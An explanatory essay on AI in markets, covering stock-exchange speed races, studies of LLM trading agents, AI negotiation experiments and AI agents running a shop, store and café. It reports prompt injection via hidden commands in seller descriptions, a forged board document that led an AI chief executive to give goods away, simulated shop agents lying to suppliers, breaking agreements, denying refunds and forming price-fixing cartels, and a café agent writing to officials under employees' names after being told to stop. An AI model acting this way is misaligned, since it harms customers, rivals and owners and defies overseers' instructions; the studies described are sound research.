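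If it failed to do so, five firms that each wanted the 500 shares would still have to outbid each other until the price was close to £10.04, and most of the gain would go to the seller. According to Chicago Booth, the proposal would make traders who see the same news compete on price instead of speed.

Batch auctions reduce the advantage of reacting to public news slightly sooner than other traders. They would do little about an AI that understood a company report a minute before anyone else. With an auction every tenth of a second, it could trade in 600 auctions before its rivals caught up. Its understanding of the report would be private information, and other traders could protect themselves only by charging a wider spread or refusing to trade.

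Another remedy is a deliberate delay, or "speed bump". An exchange can hold every attempt to accept an offer for a few milliseconds while letting withdrawals through at once. If it delayed all messages equally, they would arrive in the same order as before and the fastest firm would still win. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but can reprice certain standing orders in the meantime. The drawback of delays is that a firm that can always withdraw in time may display attractive prices that nobody manages to get.

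Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They find no broad agreement among regulators on what to do, and note that the firms that profit from the races have good reason to defend the present rules.

Defenders of fast trading reply that computers have made trading much cheaper by narrowing spreads. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move to electronic markets did this, but most of the improvement seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. Speed can also help a firm offer better prices, because a fast firm can withdraw a stale offer before anyone takes it. In London, two of the six leading firms supplied more of the offers traded in races than they took, while the other four took about five times as much as they supplied. The defence therefore holds for some fast traders,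 but investors could keep most of these benefits under batch auctions, which computers can use just as well.

### Do AI models beat the market?

Winning a race takes very little reasoning, since the program only has to detect a price change. Choosing shares that will do well over the next few weeks is a better test of reasoning, but it is hard to score because almost any collection of shares makes money in a rising market.

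In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six AI models on three periods in the US market: the 2026 rally, the 2022 decline, and the 2020 crash and recovery. Every five trading days, each model received prices, indicators and headlines for 56 large companies and decided what to buy or sell. Wang then calculated each portfolio's *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what it would have earned from its exposure to the whole market and to common styles of investing, such as holding stocks that have recently done well.

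None of the 91 runs had an alpha clearly different from zero, but a single year is so noisy that an edge would have to be about 14% a year to stand out. The average over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models probably had no useful edge. Their trades did about as well as the same trades in random companies from the same industry. In 2020 the models had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point, so they missed much of the recovery.

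Wang also shows how easily a test can overstate an AI's skill. A simple rule of buying a share after good company news and betting against it after bad news seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date. But many of those headlines had come out after that day's closing price was set. When the test used each headline only after its publication, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

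Memory causes a similar problem. One model, given no data, guessed how individual shares had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, presumably because its training data covered that year. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) had already warned that earlier studies let future information leak into their tests and favored companies that had survived.

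Tests on live markets avoid these leaks but tend to be short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that AI agents often beat simply buying and holding, but one agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to 22% depending on which model it used. With differences that large, a few months of results aren't enough to tell skill from luck.

In the largest live record of trading by LLM agents, most agents did not make a profit. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed thousands of agents that members of the public had set up to trade cryptocurrencies. In the first group, which traded real money for three weeks and paid heavy fees, 16% made a profit. In a later group, which mostly used simulated money at live prices, 15% were ahead over a week, compared with 53% of a sample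 of human retail traders.

These agents mostly used models well below the best available, and their owners' settings largely determined how much risk they took. But when Barton and colleagues gave 416 of the recorded situations to several leading models, they found no clear difference in the quality of their decisions, so stronger models didn't seem any better at this kind of short-term trading.

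AI systems that forecast well can also lose money. *ForecastGym* (2026) had four recent models make forecasts without seeing the market's price and then bet wherever their forecasts differed from it. The bets lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar when the models sold at the next opportunity. When the models held their bets until the outcome was known, they lost about 4 to 6 cents, which could have been chance. Matching expert forecasters is evidently not enough to make a profit if the price already reflects what experts think.

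Some results look much better. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system's practice account gained 34.5% in under six months, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. However, the account ran on fixed fallback rules, and the versions that used AI analysts were tested only on past data from the same months. The system also favored shares that had recently risen, which pays well in some periods, and the account's worst fall was larger than the fund's.

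Contests run for publicity are even weaker evidence. 吳 (2026), in *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數*, describes one in which six models traded simulated money for six months. ChatGPT gained 77.8% and Qwen lost 28%, while the S&P 500 rose about 13%. If none of the six had any skill and their returns varied around 13% with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the best would gain 57% on average and the worst would lose 31%.

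Professional investors have done better with AI, at least for a while. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) compared US hedge funds that used AI to choose trades with funds that did not. According to NBER's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), the AI funds earned about half a percentage point more per month before 2017. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for the funds that had adopted AI first. We would expect this if rivals learned the same methods and prices came to reflect them.

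Newer AI may have started the process again. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than other hedge funds, after adjusting for risk. They attribute this partly to the funds' own AI specialists. Other kinds of investment company gained nothing from adopting the tools, so having a capable model doesn't seem to be enough. The period is too short to show whether this lead will fade as the earlier one did.

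The most capable models could still have a profitable edge. Wang tested small and mid-size models on large companies that thousands of analysts already follow. Anyone with a system that reliably beats the market has a strong reason to use it quietly instead of publishing the results. Even a small edge can be profitable if the system trades often enough. Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, said its approach was right 50.75% of the time.

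### Why other markets may work differently

Exchanges remove most of the difficulties that come from dealing with people. Every ordinary share in a company is the same as any other, so a program can compare two offers by price alone. A standing offer binds whoever posted it, and the exchange completes the sale even if the seller later regrets it. Buyers don't need to know or trust the seller, because the clearing system makes sure they get their shares. An AI selling legal advice or buying a factory would have to persuade someone to deal with it, and thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't speed that up by as much.

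Speed may earn more in other markets than it does on exchanges, where a fast trader's rivals are machines that are nearly as fast and have already taken the easy profits. A used car may be mispriced by £1,000 instead of half a penny, and it may stay on sale for days. An AI that reads every advertisement as it appears could buy many such cars before human dealers notice them, and AI shopping agents may end up racing each other in the same way. The advantage of speed would last until rival dealers bought similar software or sellers used their own AI to check the price first.

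## Experiments with AI agents that bargain and shop

Outside exchanges, people settle many prices by negotiating, and AI agents can now negotiate for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents bought and sold Anthropic employees' belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. In part of the experiment, some employees were randomly given a more capable agent, so the results show fairly directly how much a smarter negotiator is worth.

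### A market run by AI agents

Sixty-nine employees took part. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's chat system without checking with their owners.

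The market ran four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know this. Only one of the all-Opus versions counted. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met and exchanged the goods.

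In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20 (the median was $12). One owner's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

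The four markets produced 782 deals, so the average person took part in five or six per market. Someone who lost about $2.50 on each would lose roughly $14, out of about $115 that the average person paid and received. The price estimates are less certain than the count of deals because the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 comes from that rather than from tougher haggling, though the owner gains either way.

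The better agents may have taken trades from other agents more than they created new ones. If Opus had found more trades that suited both sides, the all-Opus markets should have been the busiest. The real all-Opus market closed 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of about 196. One market is weak evidence, but the result suggests that many of Opus's extra deals came at the expense of people with Haiku agents.

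### Answering first

Anthropic's software called on the agents in random order, so speed gave an agent no advantage, though it may give a large one in an open market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft. Customers' agents look for a restaurant or a contractor that meets every requirement at the lowest price, and businesses' agents answer with offers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

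The customers' agents mostly took the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, the first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third hardly ever won. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors: the first offer won 60% of the time and the third won 13%.

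Taking the first offer costs the customer nothing if the offers are equally good. But if three suitable restaurants each quote a random price between $10 and $20, the first to reply charges $15 on average, while the cheapest charges $12.50. A restaurant whose customers take the first offer gains more by replying sooner than by cutting its price, and a lead of a moment is enough, as in the races on stock exchanges.

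The agents did worse when they had more choice. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor offer. When the search tool returned only the three best matches, the best models came close to the maximum possible gains.

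A marketplace could remove the advantage by delivering offers in batches, like the auctions that Budish and colleagues propose for stock exchanges. Telling the agents to ignore the order might not be enough. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a page of eight products in random positions. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored the top row, though each preferred different columns. Telling them to ignore position made little difference.

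Newer models seem to handle lists better. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels and presented each choice in two different orders. Five small models that anyone can download picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, regardless of which hotel it was. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to what the hotels offered, although listing order still swayed some of them.

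However, Kireyev's models saw all the hotels at once, while offers in the Microsoft market arrived one after another. The leading models in that market also ignored the order of the search results, but still took the first offer. So the hotel choices don't show that newer models have stopped taking the first offer.

More capable models also chose more consistently, but Kireyev found no sign that they agreed on what to choose. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 for one more point on a ten-point review score, while the smallest model in the same family would pay $500. Published estimates of what human guests would pay are mostly below $61. The dollar figures depend a good deal on the wording of the question, but the ranking of the models is fairly stable.

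A seller who knows which model is shopping can exploit such quirks. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite a product's description after studying competitors' sales. The product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, with a clear gain in a quarter of the cases. Rivals can rewrite their descriptions too, and a new version of the buyer's model may choose differently. After one update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top.

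### When the more capable model gets more

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired strong and weak agents directly, having nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and real estate. Stronger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Among six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the larger versions also generally did better.

Having a weaker agent hurt sellers more than buyers. Compared with deals in which both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, while sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. The likely reason is that both sides could see the retail price. Strong buyers got only about 6% off that price against a strong seller, so a weak buyer who paid full price would have paid only about 6% more. The only similar protection for weak sellers was an instruction not to sell below cost. A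 14% lower price can also take most of a seller's profit. If an item that normally sells for $100 costs the seller $80, selling it for $86 cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

In one recent study, a capable buyer seemed to bargain more fairly. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bought from the weaker GPT-5-mini, it got 52% of the surplus, close to an even split. The table shows the buyer's share in each pairing, and the other pairings explain this result.

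| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

When these models bargain with copies of themselves, the seller gets the larger share. A stronger buyer offsets that disadvantage, and the split happens to come out close to even. Switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raises the owner's share whether the owner is buying or selling. GPT-5.2 did this partly by holding out longer when it was selling.

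The effect of capability is less clear when models from different companies bargain with each other. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the surplus when it sold to the leading models of OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider predicts its share of the surplus better than its capability does. But all three companies were represented by their leading models, so the results show that models of broadly similar ability can bargain very differently, presumably because of how their makers trained them. These pairings include no case of a much weaker model beating a stronger one.

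Testing agents against the same opponent makes it easier to separate their skill from the opponent's habits. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain with the same simulated counterpart, a program with hidden price limits and set rules for making concessions. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the surplus they kept. A company that judges its agents by the number of deals they close would miss this difference.

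More capable models also created more value for both sides. When each model bargained with itself, the leading models in Liang and Xu's study achieved 99% of the possible surplus and never signed a contract that lost money for either side. The weakest group achieved 91%, and 19% of its negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for at least one side.

### When knowing more earns less

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that the less-informed side of a bargain got the larger share in all five models they tested, although in theory the better-informed side usually does. Two copies of a model bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round both named a price at the same time, and if the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing. When only one side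 knew the other's limit, the side that didn't know got between 58% and 70% of the surplus.

The uninformed side did well because it asked for more. For example, if a seller will accept no less than $1.50 for a bag of rice, a buyer who knows this might open at $1.60. A buyer who knows only that the limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 might open at $1.25, below the seller's limit. If the seller opens at $2.30 and both sides then concede at the same rate, the informed buyer pays $1.95 and the uninformed buyer pays about $1.78. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of the trials.

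Informed agents also bargained more gently than when both sides knew everything. Their messages often misled the other side, but this didn't get them a better price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agents' advantage to Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. The resemblance is only partial, because Schelling's buyer is bound to a price and would lose money by giving way. The informed agents could have taken advantage of their knowledge by holding out, but they didn't.

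Training can make a model a much tougher bargainer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. The trained model moved the price in its favor by about 45% of the surplus as a buyer and by 35% to 47% as a seller. In one seller version, the average price exceeded what the goods were worth to the untrained buyer. The trained models also became less honest, although honesty was not part of the reward. When both sides used a trained model, fewer deals closed and total gains fell by up to 14 percentage points.

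This small model hadn't shown the reversal before training, so the result doesn't prove that larger models would lose it. But it shows that developers can train a model not to bargain gently, and a firm that makes its money from negotiating has an obvious reason to do so.

Some models also ignore their own bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied negotiations over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Pairs of people typically settled at $230,000, while two copies of GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum. The researchers then gave one or both sides a good or bad alternative to the deal, and more or less time. When the agents also had details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price stayed at $225,000 in all six versions. Two copies of o4-mini settled at $235,000, the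 buyer's maximum, when the buyer had the stronger position.

Shah and colleagues also report that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small OpenAI models with a narrow range of ability. The newer models in the supply-chain negotiations did respond to their bargaining position. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was. The buyer got 71% of the surplus on average when it was much more patient, and 40% when the seller was. Rubinstein's result points in the same direction, but the theory Liang and Xu used as their benchmark predicts a much wider gap, with the buyer getting 91% in the first case and 13% in the second. The models seem to favor even splits more than a perfectly rational bargainer would.

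### What owners tell their agents

Owners can also change how an agent bargains by giving it different instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a contest in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in capability couldn't affect the results. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over a chair, a rental or a job offer.

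Agents told to be warm and friendly reached deals more often but got less from each one, while agents told to be dominant got more from each deal. In the rental and job negotiations, where each side could concede on one issue in return for a gain on another, the warm agents earned more overall because they reached deals more often.

Whether a warm or a dominant agent does better depends on how often each closes a deal and how much of the surplus it gets. For example, a warm agent that closes 90% of its negotiations and gets 45% of the surplus in each deal averages 40.5% across all its negotiations. A dominant agent that gets 55% in each deal averages 38.5% if it closes 70% of its negotiations, but 44% if it closes 80%. Dominance therefore works best against people who have no other options, because they are less likely to walk away.

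In Anthropic's market, by contrast, aggressive instructions had no clear effect. Some participants wanted their agent to be nice to colleagues, while others told it to start with very low offers. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions did get about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Such instructions didn't significantly improve the chance of a sale or lower the price buyers paid. The agents could follow instructions about style. One bargained throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its owner had asked.

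The data are too thin to support Anthropic's conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The estimate for aggressive buyers has a margin of error of about $4, judging by its reported p-value, so the true effect could be larger than the $2.45 buyers saved by having Opus. The contest had far more negotiations, and its participants spent days refining their instructions, so it was more likely to detect an effect.

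Instructions about patience had a large effect in the supply-chain negotiations. Liang and Xu found that patience explained about 14% of the variation in the buyer's share and capability only about 1%, but both sides used the same model in those negotiations, so neither had an advantage in capability. They also point out that an owner can, at no cost, tell an agent to act more patiently than the owner is. In their experiment, though, both agents were told each side's patience as a fact. In a real negotiation, the other side would have no reason to believe a claim of patience unless the owner could prove what the instructions said.

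### Does being able to walk away protect people?

The freedom to refuse a bad deal protects someone who bargains through an AI agent only if the agent refuses when it should. Zhu and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its owner's budget in about 12% of cases. Several models paid more than the retail price when they had large budgets, often because the seller's agent asked for their budget and they revealed it.

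Weak agents were also easy to trick. Bansal and colleagues let a business hide false commands in its description, such as an order that customers' agents always choose it. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. A capable agent therefore helps protect its user from dishonest sellers, at least at the present level of skill.

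The owners in Anthropic's market didn't face losses like these. Most seemed satisfied, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. The people whose agent was Haiku got a smaller share of the gains. In theory they could have increased their share by switching to a better agent, but they would first have had to notice the difference.

Participants mostly didn't seem to notice a difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. They also ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

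The ranking comes from only 28 people, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people failed to notice the difference between the models' results. If 70% of all users preferred Opus's results, a group this size would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time. People may also have had good reasons to prefer Haiku's results, such as getting a book they wanted. The near-identical fairness ratings are harder to explain in these ways.

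A single owner would need a lot of data to detect the difference. If prices of comparable items have a standard deviation of $10, someone would need about 130 deals with each agent to clearly detect a gap of $2.50. The participants had five or six deals per market. A company that signs thousands of contracts a year could measure the difference and switch agent suppliers, but a household would have to rely on published tests.

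When rival sellers offer the same product, competition protects even people who don't notice a bad deal. But a secondhand snowboard has no exact equivalent, so the agents had a range of possible prices to bargain over. Better agents should gain most on unusual goods with no published price, such as used equipment or custom work. They should gain least on standard products, as long as the buyer's agent looks at more than the first offer.

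### How much carries over to far more capable systems

Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 came from the same company and generation, so the gap between them was modest. A much larger gap might be worth far more than an eighth of the price, but it can't be worth more than the surplus as long as the weaker agent refuses deals that would make its owner worse off. In the supply-chain negotiations, a GPT-5.2 buyer facing GPT-5-mini already got 52% of the surplus, so even a perfect bargainer would have gained less than twice as much from each contract. To earn much more, it would have to find more or bigger deals.

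Several of the experiments also used models that are now long outdated, so findings such as the neglect of alternatives may not apply to the best models of late 2026. The finding that a company's stronger models get better terms than its weaker ones is more likely to last, because it appeared in both older and newer models and in several kinds of market.

The experiments mostly matched AI agents with each other, so they provide little evidence of how an ordinary person would do against a strong agent. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people bargain with the contest's agents, and found that people and AI agents gave similar ratings of how an agent had treated them. This supports the findings about warmth but doesn't measure how much money a person would lose.

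The stakes were also low. Few people will investigate a deal over a $20 item, but someone selling a house or a company would hire advisers and ask for several bids. Larger stakes would also give the other side more reason to pay for the best agent and train it to bargain ruthlessly.

Reputation hardly counted in any of these markets. Anthropic's market lasted a week, Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, and the agents in the Microsoft market didn't learn from one purchase to the next. An agent that misled its partner therefore lost no future business. If millions of people used the same agent, the agents it dealt with could keep records of its behavior, and it would lose business if it habitually deceived people or pressed them too hard. The same records would help an honest agent close deals faster, which might be worth more to its owner than a few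 extra dollars on each one.

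## AI systems at work in real businesses

A shop needs repeat customers, and a one-week market is too short to test how an AI agent deals with them. In early 2025, Anthropic began to study this by letting an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Its partner was Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses and observes the results.

### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers on the company's chat system. It could also pay Andon Labs by the hour to fill the shelves. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

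Claudius lost money, although it did some of the work well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone wanted, and it started taking pre-orders after a customer suggested it. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

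Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. If an item costs the shop $8 and sells for $10, that discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius said it would abolish discount codes, then began offering them again within days. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. Its worst losses came from buying many of these cubes and selling them for less than it paid, because it had quoted prices without checking their cost.

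Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes. If so, the model may have been able to make better decisions than it did.

Andon Labs had similar trouble with its other agents. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). When a customer asked to buy credit for future purchases, one agent sold it at the happy-hour price. If that price was 20% off, the customer paid $8 for $10 of goods, so the shop was in effect borrowing $8 and repaying $10, perhaps a few weeks later.

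### Newer models and a checklist

Anthropic then replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and changed how the shop worked. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this second phase, describes an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, records of customers and orders, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Claudius also now had to check a new product's price and delivery time before giving a quote. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The shop now rarely had a week with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London.

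Anthropic counts the checking procedure among the changes that helped most and compares it to the institutional memory of a human firm. This fits Grace's argument that people get much of their power from knowledge that others have passed on. But the models, tools and procedures all changed within a few months, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from greater intelligence.

Anthropic also put an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash in charge of Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

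That makes copies of a model less useful for checking each other's work. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of mistakes, only 1% get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy that misses the same mistakes as the first, 10% still get through.

Customers kept finding ways to trick the agents. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted the same way. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member named Mihir was the new chief executive. Both agents were also willing to agree in advance on a price for onions in January, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

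Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* gave the system a harder test in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters also forged a document saying the company's board had suspended the AI chief executive's powers. The chief executive accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

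At Anthropic, the shop improved partly because employees got tired of pressing for deals. A business open to the public can't count on its customers getting tired. If a trick has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, there is a 95% chance that it will work at least once in 300 attempts, and whoever finds it can tell everyone else.

### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated vending machine, so it can repeat the same year many times. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent manages stock and prices while dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

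Claude Opus 4.6 scored about $8,000. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That is about 40% more, but only 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could earn. The $63,000 is a calculation (about $206 a day for 302 days), so we don't know how many people would earn that much.

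In another version, several models run competing machines. TechFeed reports scores of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5. TechRepublic attributes the record of $11,182 to this version, but TechFeed reports it as the average for Opus 5 operating alone. Opus 5 finished behind Sol although it broke more agreements with its rivals (11, against two for Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3), lied to suppliers about having better offers, and ignored complaints from customers who should have had refunds.

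Some dishonesty may still be profitable in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less. Claude Fable 5 behaved more like the earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it invented a competing quote to get a lower price and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In a separate business simulation, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

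I doubt that profits made this way would carry over to a real business. Price-fixing is illegal in most rich countries, and a supplier who discovers a lie can raise prices or warn others. The simulation also leaves out attracting customers, which is a large part of shopkeeping. A program supplies them, though the agent still has to set a sensible price.

### A store and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by Luna, an AI agent that uses Claude models. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

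By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who went in on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers, although the location was good. The stock included board games, soap dispensers and random paperbacks. To buy a soda, the reporter had to call Luna on a telephone while a human clerk stood at the counter, and Luna misheard the brand, Olipop, as "lollipop".

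The clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Still, he called Luna a "decent manager" and liked how flexible it was about time off.

In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, has run a café since mid-April. It began well, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff, getting permits for outdoor seating and opening accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Ordering supplies went much worse. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

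Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account of the first week, when the company's AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames some of the strange orders on memory. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an old order drops out of that text, Mona forgets placing it.

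The café started with 300,000 kronor and had 18,486 left by June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) had reported in May that much of the money went on one-time setup costs, which makes the decline less alarming.

The later fall in sales is more worrying. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks. If the average purchase was 80 kronor, that is about 40 purchases a day. According to Tuutti's (2026) *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in. Perhaps people came once to see the AI and had no reason to return.

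Better ordering can't make a café with so few customers profitable. Suppose each purchase leaves 50 kronor after ingredients, and one barista costs 1,200 kronor a day. The café needs 24 purchases a day to pay the barista, before rent. With 10, it would lose 700 kronor a day even if the AI were free and never made a mistake.

But there was no identical café with a human manager for comparison. Many new cafés fail, and these two businesses may have had the wrong concept or location. Andon Labs also set them up to learn about AI, and a store run for profit would not make customers buy a soda by telephone.

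Both businesses also relied on people's legal standing. Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). In Stockholm, Mona wrote to city officials under the names of two employees, and did so again after being told to stop. Mona may have used their names because it could not sign anything in its own, but its reason isn't clear.

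### Which mistakes a smarter model would avoid

The failures fall roughly into three groups.

| Failure | Examples | What has helped |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and reasoning | Repeat orders, eggs without a stove, selling below cost, forgetting a policy | Showing costs on screen, checklists, newer models |
| Trusting people too much | Discounts on request, the false vote, the fake board document | Firmer instructions, payment in advance, customers losing interest |
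| Misjudging what people want | A $3 drink beside a free one, a store full of things few people buy | Pre-orders and customers' suggestions, a little |

The first group looks temporary. Models are getting better at long tasks, and ordinary software can remember how many gloves a café owns.

Gullibility is also partly a lack of cognitive capability, and the more capable agents in Microsoft's simulated market were harder to trick. But a shopkeeper has to be willing to refuse people, and developers can train a model to be tougher without making it smarter. The models running the shops were too generous and the simulated vendors were too ruthless, so the difficulty may be getting a model to be both firm and honest.

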